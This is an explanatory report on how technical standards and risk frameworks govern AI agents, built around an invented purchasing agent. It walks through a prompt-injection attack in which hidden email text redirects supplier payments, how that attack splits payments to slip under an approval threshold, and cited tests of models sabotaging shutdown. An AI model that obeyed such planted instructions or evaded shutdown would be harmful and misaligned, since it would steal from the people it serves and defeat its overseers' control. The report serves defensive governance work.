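# Technical standards and risk frameworks in the governance of AI agents

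## What AI agents, technical standards and risk frameworks are

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, with limited step-by-step human direction. For example, a chatbot can suggest a flight, while an agent can also book it, pay for it and send the itinerary to the hotel. Agents write and repair software and handle customer requests. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, reports that agents also increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

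Governing AI agents requires deciding what an agent may do, who is responsible for it and how an outsider could check. Legislatures have decided some of this, but much of the detail is in technical standards and risk frameworks. Technical standards are published specifications or requirements, agreed through a recognised process, that people can use to check products or organisations. Risk frameworks are structured sets of outcomes and practices for finding, judging and reducing risk. Most of these documents are voluntary until a law or contract makes them binding.

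### The parts of an agent

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which defines an agent as a system that takes in information from its environment and can "autonomously execute actions in service of a specified goal". An agent typically has at least one generative model and scaffolding, the software around the model that equips it with tools. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and software to coordinate them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add memory, outside data sources and planning routines to these components.

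These parts usually run in a loop. The scaffolding sends the model a text that contains the goal, a description of each tool and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with the name of a tool and its inputs, for instance a search of the supplier list. The scaffolding runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends the updated text back. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software stops the run. Memory is material that the scaffolding stores and includes in later texts, so a line stored on Monday can affect a payment on Friday. A sub-agent is another such loop with its own instructions and tools.

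The model only produces text, and the software around it turns that text into actions. A company can therefore put a spending limit in the payment software, where nothing the model writes can change it. A buyer also learns fairly little about an agent from a test of the model alone, because one company may connect the model to a product catalogue and another may connect the same model to a bank account.

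### An invented purchasing agent

A hypothetical company runs a purchasing agent that reads emails from suppliers, compares quotes, negotiates with a supplier's own agent and pays invoices of up to $5,000. The agent pays about 2,000 invoices a month, so it could pay out up to about $10 million a month without a person approving any individual payment.

An email arrives that looks like an ordinary note about a delivery date. Below the signature, in white letters on a white background, is an instruction to replace the supplier's bank details with a new account number. A clerk would not see the instruction, but the scaffolding passes the full text of the email to the model.

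This attack is called prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, and they lead the agent to act for the attacker. It works because the model receives the company's instructions and the stranger's email as parts of one text and cannot reliably tell which words carry authority. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that web searches can also bring hostile instructions into the text. If the attack on the purchasing agent succeeds, the agent will send all payments for the supplier's next invoices to the thief, each below the $5,000 limit and within the agent's authority.

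NIST, NSA and CISA already have a term for this kind of failure. They define a "control incident" as one involving significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. They count an action that results from prompt injection as instructed, because an adversary gave the instruction. So although the money is gone in both cases, an agent that changed the bank details unprompted could be the source of a control incident, while an agent that followed the instructions in white letters would not be the primary cause of one.

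### Why agents strain rules written for chatbots

Rules for models that only produce text mostly concern the text itself, such as whether it is accurate or labelled, and whether the model refuses to explain how to make a weapon. They assume that a person reads the output and decides what to do. Agents weaken that assumption in four ways.

AI agents carry out tasks themselves, so their mistakes can take effect before a person notices them. If a chatbot gives a clerk the wrong account number, the clerk may notice before paying. An AI purchasing agent sends the money itself, and a bank transfer is hard to reverse.

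AI agents hold credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that open other systems, so anyone who takes control of an agent can use them too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action is recorded under the trusted agent's name. A rule requiring the agent's text to be accurate would not catch any of this. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program with high privileges that does for an outsider what the outsider could not do alone.

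Delegation means passing limited authority from a person or organisation to an agent, or from one agent to another. For example, the purchasing agent might start a sub-agent to chase a late delivery and give it access to the mailbox. If one agent fully trusts another, an attacker who compromises the trusted agent can reach both. After a few handovers, it may be hard to establish whether a person authorised a payment and, if so, who.

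Agents also interact with systems run by other parties. When a buyer's agent negotiates with a supplier's agent, the two companies have opposing interests in the price, and their agents probably come from different developers. Neither company sets the rules for the other's agent or can test every pairing in advance, and a rule that binds one developer covers at best one side of the negotiation.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners conclude that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It is hard to describe an agent that can send out up to $10 million a month as doing such a task, however small each payment is. The advice also seems inconsistent with the agencies' own remark about critical infrastructure. Organisations are adopting agents for work that the advice would rule out, so the practical problem is how to govern the agents already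 doing that work.

### Standards, frameworks and their neighbours

Official-looking documents about good practice fall into six kinds, though people often call them all "standards". The kind of document determines who can check compliance and what happens to a company that ignores it.

The smallest unit is a *control*, a specific safeguard that reduces a named risk, such as the $5,000 limit or a log of every payment.

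A *technical standard* is a set of requirements that a tester can check a product or an organisation against. For example, OAuth 2.0 specifies how a program can get limited access to an account without the owner's password. Two engineers working independently can each build one side of an OAuth connection, and the two sides should work together if both engineers followed the specification. If the two sides do not work together, a third engineer can usually show who departed from it.

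A *risk framework* is looser than a technical standard. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), released as version 1.0 in January 2023, lists outcomes and lets its users choose how to reach them. Two companies can both follow it in good faith and set different spending limits for their agents, or one may decide not to use an agent at all. There is no clear pass-or-fail test for following a framework, as there is for software that implements OAuth.

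A general framework has to suit organizations as different as hospitals and banks, so its publishers also write *profiles*, which are versions adapted to one technology, sector or use. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017, revised September 2026) lists a concept note for an AI RMF profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

*Guidance* is advice on how to do a job well. An example is the October 2026 document from NIST, NSA and CISA, which sets out ten voluntary practices, from technical safeguards before an incident to public disclosure after one. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks, but they say it may also apply to those that deploy such agents, as the purchasing company does.

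A *regulation* is a binding rule that a public authority can enforce. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is one, and a company that breaks it risks a fine.

The same safeguard can appear in most of these documents. The first practice in the October guidance is to limit an agent's access to what its task needs. NIST, NSA and CISA list the code PR.AA-05 beside it, which refers to an outcome on access permissions in an older risk framework, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0. The invented company might turn that outcome into a control that lets the agent open the purchasing mailbox but not payroll. Its engineers might build the control with a technical standard, using OAuth to issue a token that works only for that mailbox. All of these steps are voluntary, though a regulation could make some version of them compulsory.

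That cross-reference is also relevant to a disagreement about how much new guidance agents require. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, arguing that AI systems are IT systems and face many of the same threats. Yet they concede that the relevant standards are immature and that governance designed for human actors does not always apply to agents. NIST, NSA and CISA take a middle position. They tie most of their technical safeguards to the older framework, then add practices for systems whose behaviour varies from run to run, such as expecting that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their own environment. The older material seems to work well for access rights but offers much less on negotiation between two companies' agents.

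### Who writes the documents

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, publishes frameworks, guidelines and measurement methods, but has no power to regulate AI companies. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) jointly publish international standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC publish European standards, including those that the European Commission requests in support of the AI Act. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the technical rules of the internet, including OAuth. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes specifications for the web, such as the one for signing in to sites without a password. Open-source foundations, of which the Linux Foundation is the best known, host shared software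 and its specifications, including protocols for agents.

These bodies reach decisions by different procedures and at different speeds, and their documents are used to check different things. An auditor who applies ISO/IEC 42001 can establish whether the purchasing company has a working process for judging AI risks, but the company could pass that audit and still own an agent that follows the instructions in white letters. An OAuth test can show that the agent's token is sound, but not whether anyone at the company thought about fraud.

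### Why US documents now say "SI"

Many of the American sources from late 2026 do not use the term AI. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), federal agencies must replace "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy papers, as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and earlier documents keep the old term.

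The order changed the name but not the meaning. For now, SI covers whatever federal law already defines as AI, which is roughly any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. An "SI agent" in a NIST document is therefore an ordinary AI agent, and the purchasing agent would count as one. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that outside government, superintelligence typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The definition may still change. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new one for Congress.

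NIST's centre for AI testing and standards has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. It now appears as CAISSI, and NIST's list of the centre's publications has entries under all three names. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial systems. Its staff also help companies write voluntary standards.

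| Earlier name | Name since the order |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence (AI) | Super Intelligence (SI) |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
| NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems | NIST SP 2400-102 (draft, November 2026) |
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (draft, December 2026) |

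In the earlier edition of its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025) offered to identify "current challenges in the life cycle of AI systems". *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the draft of the new edition by Vassilev, Hamin and colleagues (2026), repeats the phrase with "SI" in place of "AI". The draft also adds new material, including a separate index of attacks on agents, which NIST (2026) presented as the draft's focus. The successor to the AI RMF is also a draft, which NIST (2026) released for public comment on 9 December.

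Usage remains mixed. Giella found both terms on the websites of the State Department and the Department of Energy, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Dickey (2026), in *AI by any other name?*, expects organisations to have to manage two vocabularies, with "SI" in federal papers and "AI" in state laws, contracts and supplier questionnaires. A contract that obliges the purchasing company to follow "the NIST AI Risk Management Framework" may leave room for argument about whether a framework with another name has replaced it.

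## How the NIST risk framework is applied to an agent

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the AI RMF, divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers the organisation's rules and responsibilities, Map covers the system and its setting, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers the decisions that follow. The functions break down into 19 categories and 72 numbered subcategories, each of which describes an outcome in a sentence or two. The outcome in Govern 1.6, for example, is that the organisation has a way to inventory its AI systems.

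Users may choose the subcategories that suit them and work in almost any order, but NIST expects most to start with Map once the Govern arrangements are in place. It also expects them to return to earlier steps as the system changes. NIST repeatedly asks for documentation, but the Core contains no forms, so the documents described below are examples of what the hypothetical purchasing company might write for itself.

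NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has no subcategory specifically about agents. It now carries a notice that a revision is in progress, but it remains the finished edition while NIST takes comments on the draft SI RMF 2.0. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These changes have little bearing on, for example, an agent that pays invoices.

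### Govern: who answers for the agent

Under Govern, the company starts with the laws that apply to it, its existing policies and its leaders' view of acceptable risk, and uses these to decide who is responsible for the agent. NIST asks executive leaders to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk (Govern 2.3) and companies to document roles and lines of communication (Govern 2.1). In the invented company, the finance director is responsible for the purchasing agent, an engineer on call can switch it off at any hour, and the purchasing team reports odd behaviour to both of them.

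The company also has to state its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is willing to bear, because Govern 1.3 makes the level of risk management depend on it. The tolerance has to be specific enough to compare with test results. For example, the finance director might accept an average fraud loss of $500 a month through the agent, and no more than $10,000 from any single attack.

Some of the other Govern outcomes require more work for an agent than for a chatbot. Govern 6 covers third-party software and data, so the company has to know who supplies the model and the email connection, and plan for the failure of either. Govern 1.7 covers the safe retirement of a system. A company can retire a chatbot mostly by taking down a web page. To retire the purchasing agent, it also has to cancel a payment key and a mailbox password, and check whether any sub-agent is still following up on a late delivery.

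At the end of the Govern function, the company has a short policy and an entry for the agent in its AI inventory. The entry lists the agent's owner and credentials, the risk tolerance, and the steps for retiring the agent.

### Map: what the agent can do and what could go wrong

For Map, the company gathers the vendor's documentation, a list of the tools the agent can call, reports of incidents elsewhere and the views of people outside the project. It then writes down the agent's purpose, its scope (Map 3.3), its outside components (Map 4) and how people will oversee it (Map 3.5).

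The scope "Pays supplier invoices of up to $5,000" accurately describes the agent's purpose, but it omits the agent's ability to edit suppliers' bank details, the permission that makes the hidden-email attack work. A list of the agent's tools and what each one can change would reveal that permission.

The company next lists possible harms. A hidden instruction could redirect payments. The agent could pay an invoice twice, reveal one supplier's quote to another, or agree to a poor price in a negotiation. Under Map 5.1, the company uses past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders to estimate the likelihood and size of each impact. A company among the first in its trade to use such an agent will have little of this evidence, so its early estimates will be largely guesses.

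Map produces a description of the system and a risk register, a table that lists each risk with an estimate and an owner. NIST expects users to know enough by this point to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. The company could drop the project here, or continue with an agent that compares quotes but cannot pay anyone.

### Measure: how often the agent fails

Measure starts with the risk register. Under NIST's framework, the organisation chooses measurements for the most significant risks first and records any risks it cannot or will not measure (Measure 1.1). Tests should resemble the conditions in which the system will work (Measure 2.3), and people who did not build it should take part in the assessments (Measure 1.3).

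An employee from another department could send 100 supplier emails containing hidden instructions and a dummy bank account to a copy of the purchasing agent. If the agent obeys the instructions in 20 of them, the attack's estimated success rate is 20%. NIST also asks for measures of uncertainty, and with 100 trials, the true rate for emails like these probably lies between about 13% and 29%. A thief who keeps rewriting the email until it works may well succeed more often than the employee did, and that range does not account for this.

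The test result also goes out of date if the vendor replaces the model or the purchasing team connects a new tool, so Measure 2.4 covers monitoring while the system is in use. The company has no obvious way to measure some risks in the register, such as its agent getting an unfair price from a supplier's agent, because it never learns what price the supplier would have accepted. Under Measure 1.1, it would record that gap in the test report, alongside the methods and results.

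### Manage: what to do about each risk

In the Manage function, the company uses the risk register and the test report to make decisions. It decides again whether the agent should go ahead (Manage 1.1) and ranks the risks by impact, likelihood and available resources (Manage 1.2). NIST lists four kinds of response to the serious risks (Manage 1.3). For redirected payments, the company could mitigate the risk by having a person approve large payments, transfer it to an insurer, avoid it by letting the agent prepare payments that only a clerk can send, or accept it and record why.

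Manage 2.1 also calls for a comparison with alternatives that do not use AI, a step that a project's enthusiasts may skip. Ordinary accounting software can match an invoice number to a purchase order and pay the agreed amount. It cannot negotiate, but it also does not interpret the text of emails, so it cannot follow an instruction hidden there in white letters.

The company then writes down the risk that remains. Manage 1.4 concerns remaining risks to those who acquire the system and to its end users. A supplier whose money goes to a thief is neither, so a company that read only this subcategory could leave out its suppliers. Map 5.1 is broader and would include them because it covers impacts on other organisations.

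The final document is a treatment plan, which records the chosen response to each risk, the remaining risk, the monitoring arrangements, and who can switch the agent off (Manage 2.4).

### The expected loss from hidden instructions

A finance director will want to compare the risk with other costs, which is easier in dollars. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) introduces draft guidance on this practice, under which organisations describe technology risks, including those from AI, in financial terms that executives can set beside their other risks. The usual tool is an expected loss, the average loss over many months. For the purchasing agent it is a product of four numbers:

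expected monthly loss = attacks per month × share the agent obeys × share the controls miss × loss per successful attack

Suppose two emails with hidden instructions arrive each month, the agent obeys 20% of such instructions, and each successful attack costs $4,000. With no further control, the expected loss is 2 × 0.20 × $4,000, or $1,600 a month. That is more than three times the director's tolerance of $500.

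The $1,600 monthly loss is an average. If the two attacks succeed or fail independently, the company loses nothing in 64% of months, $4,000 in 32% and $8,000 in 4%. A company that watched the agent for only three months could easily conclude that there was no problem, since it would see no losses about a quarter of the time.

Suppose a person must approve every payment above $1,000 and catches 90% of the fraudulent ones. The expected loss falls from $1,600 to $160 a month. If 300 of the 2,000 monthly invoices are above $1,000 and each takes three minutes to check, approval takes 15 hours a month. At $40 an hour, the company spends $600 to save $1,440.

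The company does not check everything because approving all 2,000 invoices would take 100 hours and cost $4,000 a month, which is more than the total expected loss. A threshold therefore looks sensible, and $1,000 looks like a good one.

The attacker then learns about the threshold, which need not be difficult, because a supplier may notice that larger invoices take a day longer to clear. In the next hidden instruction, the attacker tells the agent to send four payments of $990 instead of one of $4,000, and nobody reviews them. The expected loss returns to $1,584, but the treatment plan still lists it as $160.

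The attacker can also steal more than the original estimate of about $4,000, because nothing limits the theft to that amount once each payment is small enough to pass. Forty payments of $990 would be only 2% of the agent's monthly total. A single success would then cost $39,600, almost four times the director's limit for one attack, and the expected loss would be $15,840 a month.

| Attack and control | Share missed | Loss per success | Expected monthly loss |
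|---|---|---|---|
| One payment of $4,000, no approval | 100% | $4,000 | $1,600 |
| One payment of $4,000, approval above $1,000 | 10% | $4,000 | $160 |
| Four payments of $990, approval above $1,000 | 100% | $3,960 | $1,584 |
| Forty payments of $990, approval above $1,000 | 100% | $39,600 | $15,840 |

The multiplication is correct in every row, but the inputs are not fixed. A thief chooses the size of each payment and the number of emails, and will choose them with the control in mind. Sending ten emails a month instead of two raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 36% to 89%. Expected loss works well for a hazard like hail, because hailstones do not change size when a farmer puts up a net.

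A better control would apply to a step the thief cannot avoid, which in this attack is getting the money into a new bank account. Before changing a supplier's bank details, the company could have an employee telephone the supplier on a number already in its files. It could also cap total payments to a changed account at $4,000 for the first month. If the phone call stops 90% of the false changes, the expected loss goes back to $160, and splitting the payments no longer helps the thief. With 40 genuine changes a month at ten minutes each, the calls would take less than seven hours a month. A thief who fooled the employee could still wait out the first month, and attacks would change, so the company would have to repeat the exercise.

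The AI RMF allows for all of this. Under Measure 1.2, users regularly reassess whether existing controls work, and a careful team might find the $990 attack that way. But no subcategory specifically covers how an attacker would respond to each control, so a company could document every outcome in good faith and still report the $160 figure.

### What the Berkeley profile adds

Researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity have written more specific guidance. Their earlier profile of the AI RMF, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), left detailed treatment of agents to a future version. In February 2026, Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues published the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, which keeps NIST's four functions and adds material on agents to them.

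One addition is a scale of autonomy. According to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), it runs from L0, where a person controls the system directly, to L5, where the system is fully autonomous and users only observe. The Berkeley paper recommends that governance increase with autonomy. At L4 and L5, it calls for emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and role-based permissions.

The purchasing agent does not fit neatly at one point on such a scale, because under the $1,000 rule an employee approves its large payments and at most looks over its small ones afterwards. If the company rated the agent by its large payments, it could conclude that a person is in charge, which would be wrong for 1,700 of the agent's 2,000 monthly invoices. Rating each type of action separately, or rating the agent by its most autonomous action, would be safer.

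The Berkeley authors also expand Map 3.5, the subcategory on human oversight. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a critical commentary, describes the checkpoints they recommend. Some depend on quantities, such as how long the agent has run unsupervised or how many API calls (requests to other software) it has made. Others depend on the kind of request, such as one outside the agent's predefined scope. The purchasing company might pause its agent after an hour of unsupervised work and whenever the agent tries to open a mailbox other than its own.

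For shutdown, the Berkeley profile builds on Govern 1.7 and Manage 2.4. In version 1.0 of the NIST framework, Manage 2.4 covers only the mechanisms for disengaging a system whose behaviour does not match its intended use, and the people responsible for them. According to PPC Land, the profile adds that some events should trigger an automatic shutdown, including access to systems or data outside the agent's authorised scope. The profile also recommends that the organisation decide in advance, by severity, whether to stop the agent completely or only withdraw some of its abilities. The organisation should keep a manual shutdown method as a last resort, prevent the agent from getting around a shutdown, and investigate the cause before restarting.

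Partial shutdown suits the purchasing agent well. If the company suspects that someone has redirected a payment, it can pause the payment tool and let the agent keep comparing quotes. If it could only shut down the whole agent, it might hesitate because deliveries would stop too.

The profile departs furthest from version 1.0 in its treatment of groups of agents. It warns that an agent that is safe by itself may contribute to harm when it works with others. One agent's false statement can become another agent's input, and a malicious instruction can spread between agents like a computer worm. The profile recommends testing agents together, comparing the group's performance with that of single agents working on parts of the same task, and limiting what agents may share.

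In the invented case, the company might let its agent tell the supplier's agent the quantity and the delivery date, but never its maximum price or a competitor's quote. It could enforce this by keeping both figures out of the text that its agent receives. Testing the two agents together is harder, because the supplier doesn't have to provide its agent for tests and may replace it the following week.

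Much of the profile deals with more extreme dangers, including agents that copy themselves, deceive their evaluators or help with biological attacks. Where people cannot inspect an agent's reasoning well enough, the profile recommends treating the agent as untrusted and confining it with strict external limits. A purchasing department will not need most of this material, though the advice on external limits is useful at any scale. According to PPC Land, the profile also acknowledges that many ways of measuring these risks are underdeveloped and that managing agents takes more resources than managing general-purpose AI. The resources required are a real obstacle for a company whose total expected loss is $1,600 a month.

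### Objections to the profile's controls

The Stanford commentary objects that the Berkeley profile's checkpoints come too late, its shutdown procedures don't cover sub-agents, and its controls treat an agent's scope as fixed. The commentary's author is promoting a rival catalogue of 48 controls, but still calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for managing the risks of agents.

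The author argues that checkpoints come too late because agents plan, call tools and delegate within a single cycle of work, and have already made the decisions that matter by the time a threshold triggers a review. The author proposes requiring approval before any sensitive action.

This description is right about checkpoints that count time or calls. If the purchasing agent pauses after an hour, it may already have paid a dozen invoices, and a review can only discover the theft. The description is less convincing for the whole profile. PPC Land reports that the Berkeley profile also recommends mandatory human review of high-risk actions, human approval of external communications, and validation of an agent's plans before it acts on them. All of these can happen before the harm.

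An agent acts through tool calls, and the surrounding software can hold any of them until a person approves it. This contradicts the author's further claim that agents do not work in discrete steps at which anyone could insert a checkpoint. The approval gate that the author prefers depends on being able to hold calls in this way. Someone still has to decide in advance which actions are sensitive, which is difficult in practice. For example, a gate for payments above $1,000 would let through 40 payments of $990 each.

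The shutdown objection seems stronger. The agent may already have handed tasks and keys to sub-agents, which keep working after it stops. As Stanford Law School puts it, "Killing the parent does not recall the children." PPC Land's account of the profile covers partial shutdown and the withdrawal of an agent's authorisations. Either could help, though no form of shutdown reverses a completed bank transfer. If a sub-agent uses the main agent's access to the mailbox, cancelling that access stops both. If the sub-agent has its own key, the company has to know that the key exists, so it needs an up-to-date list of every sub-agent and credential, and a tested way to cancel them together.

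The Stanford author adds that an agent might work around its own shutdown, and notes that the profile cites tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100. That figure is not a rate for agents in ordinary use, but it is a good reason to put the switch where the agent cannot reach it. For example, if the company can cancel the payment key at its bank, the cancellation works whatever the model writes.

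The Stanford commentary objects to how the Berkeley document handles scope. According to the commentary, the document acknowledges under Map 3.3 that an agent's scope can expand and contract with its objectives, but then relies on permissions set in advance, which cannot keep up with those changes. The commentary recommends software that checks each action against approved limits as it happens.

Fixed permissions are a weakness only if the agent needs to exceed them. An agent may change its plan twenty times in a morning without needing a higher payment limit, and keeping that limit fixed is a protection. The author's own remedy includes lists of allowed actions, which somebody also has to write in advance. The more serious problem is that permitted actions can combine into something nobody meant to permit. The purchasing agent may read emails, edit supplier records and pay invoices. Each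 permission looks reasonable by itself, but the three together make theft possible. PPC Land reports a similar warning about capabilities in the Berkeley paper, that an agent's risk is more than the sum of its functions.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government approached the same problems from the perspective of a company about to deploy an agent. Its digital ministry (MDDI) launched a voluntary framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes the framework as the first of its kind. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which developed it, issued version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

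IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has four parts, in roughly the order a company would need them. The company first assesses the risks and sets limits on the agent. It then makes particular people accountable, puts technical controls in place, and tells users what the agent can do and what they are responsible for. A company using the AI RMF has to work out which of its 72 subcategories are relevant to agents. IMDA's framework addresses agents directly, but it is aimed at organisations that deploy them and offers less to a company that trains models.

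IMDA distinguishes an agent's *action-space*, the range of things its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its *autonomy*, how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal. A single scale of autonomy can blur the two, but the company can reduce one without changing the other. If it removes the tool for editing bank details, the hidden instruction in the email can no longer redirect payments by changing the supplier's record, while the agent still works without supervision and decides which quote is best.

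IMDA describes four levels of agent autonomy, based on how closely people are involved. At the most cautious level, the agent proposes actions and a person approves each one. At the second, the agent and the person work together, and the agent needs approval for significant steps. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps or failures, and at the fourth, people only observe. IMDA draws on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a paper from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute that defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a company can give a very capable agent little autonomy.

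One of IMDA's examples of a critical step is "making a payment above a predefined amount". This is the $1,000 rule, and it has the same weakness, because payments below the limit need no approval. IMDA also suggests requiring approval for irreversible actions, which would cover a bank transfer of $990, since it is as hard to reverse as one of $4,000. But then a person would have to approve all 2,000 payments, and IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight becomes impractical at scale. Requiring approval for changes of bank details is better, because they happen far less often than payments and the theft depends on one.

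IMDA pays particular attention to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without properly checking it. The earlier calculation assumed that the approver catches 90% of fraudulent payments. But in the original attack, the approver sees about 300 payments a month and a fraudulent one only every two or three months, or roughly one in 750. Someone who has clicked "approve" 700 times in a row may not read the next payment closely. If the approver catches only half the fraud, the expected loss is $800 a month, which again exceeds the director's tolerance.

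Version 1.5 includes ways to notice this, such as tracking how often people overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. An approver who takes two seconds over each invoice is probably not checking the account number. The company could also add a few false invoices to the queue each month and measure what share the approver stops, instead of assuming 90%.

According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the framework also recommends that agents have access to only the tools and data they need, and that each have its own identity tied to a supervising agent or user. Companies should prepare ways to take a malfunctioning agent offline. Giving every agent an identity would help with the shutdown problem, because a company has to identify sub-agents before it can stop them.

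### How experts ranked a risk framework for agents

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rank options for security work. "Develop a risk management framework for agentic AI" ranked tenth for importance and fourth for cost-effectiveness.

The candidate priorities came from interviews with senior people in AI governance, cyber security and AI development. Fourteen workshop participants from industry, government and civil society then refined and scored the most promising ones, and seven more experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. The importance score is the average of the experts' ratings. Cost-effectiveness compares importance with the effort required and with how much others are already doing, so a moderately important project can score well if it is fairly easy and neglected.

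This seems to have happened to the agent framework. The experts ranked a related project, detailed permissions for agents' interactions with the outside world, third for importance but outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness. They apparently considered control over what agents can access more valuable, and a general risk framework easier to achieve. The purchasing agent example somewhat supports this view. A permission that kept the agent away from bank details would have stopped the theft, while the risk framework at best leads someone to notice that the permission is missing.

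The rankings deserve only moderate weight. The organisers convened a group of experts rather than surveying the field, and with 14 people scoring, inviting a few different people might have moved an item several places. The experts were also thinking about how to secure the most advanced AI systems against capable adversaries, and a panel of accountants or hospital managers might have ordered the list differently.

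Some of the researchers also disclose a financial interest in the study's findings. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents and could gain from wider use of agent risk frameworks. RAND, the research organisation where several others work, had independent reviewers examine the study with these conflicts in mind.

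The cost-effectiveness rank may also already be out of date. It depends on how little work others are doing, and Singapore and the Berkeley researchers both published frameworks for agents in the first two months of 2026.

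## Security controls, identity and permissions for agents

The purchasing company's risk register includes the entry "a hidden instruction could redirect payments". To act on it, the company needs a control specific enough for an engineer to build, such as "No change to a supplier's bank details takes effect until an employee has confirmed it by telephone". "Protect against prompt injection" is too vague. An auditor can test the telephone rule by trying to change an account without the call.

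To choose a control, the company traces the attack step by step. The attack succeeds only if the email reaches the agent, the model follows the instruction, the supplier database accepts a new account number, and the bank sends the money. A filter may catch some hostile emails and a better model may refuse more often, but both will sometimes fail, and the thief can keep trying. The database is a better place for a control because ordinary software determines whether to accept the change.

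### NIST's catalogue of controls

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy controls and enhancements, grouped into 20 families such as access control and incident response. US federal agencies have to use it for their own systems, and many companies borrow from it. Each control has a code and a requirement, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in.

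Control AC-6, on least privilege, limits users and "processes acting on behalf of users" to the access their tasks require. The quoted phrase predates today's agents but describes them well. One way to apply the control would be to deny the purchasing agent access to payroll.

Enhancement AC-3(2) requires two authorised people to approve actions the organisation chooses. The company could choose changes to suppliers' bank details. But NIST wrote this enhancement with dishonest employees in mind, and its explanation refers to two individuals. If the agent proposes a change and one employee confirms it, an auditor could reasonably count one approval or two. Adding a second employee would increase the time needed to check 40 changes a month from just under seven hours to just over thirteen.

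Other controls fit less well. SI-10 requires a system to check that its inputs are valid, which helps against a malformed account number. The thief's account number would pass because it is correctly formed and belongs to a real account.

### Overlays for single agents and groups of agents

Choosing from a thousand controls is slow, so NIST and others publish *overlays*, which are selections of controls adapted to one kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). The identity consultancy IDMWORKS reports that two of the five use cases planned for COSAiS are single-agent and multi-agent systems. The other three are generative AI assistants, predictive AI and the work of AI developers.

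IDMWORKS describes the overlays as still in development. Attribit ID, a website that advises company boards on identity, reported that NIST had published none for agents as of March 2026. Until final versions exist, the purchasing company has to choose controls and fill in the blanks itself.

The single-agent overlay is probably easier to write, because existing controls on access, logging and accounts mostly need new examples. The catalogue does not clearly cover some problems that arise with groups of agents. For example, the purchasing agent might ask a sub-agent to do something that the purchasing agent is not allowed to do itself. A useful multi-agent overlay would have to specify whose permissions apply.

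### Three lists of what can go wrong

Writing an overlay also requires a list of threats to check the selected controls against. Three recent documents provide such lists, each organized differently.

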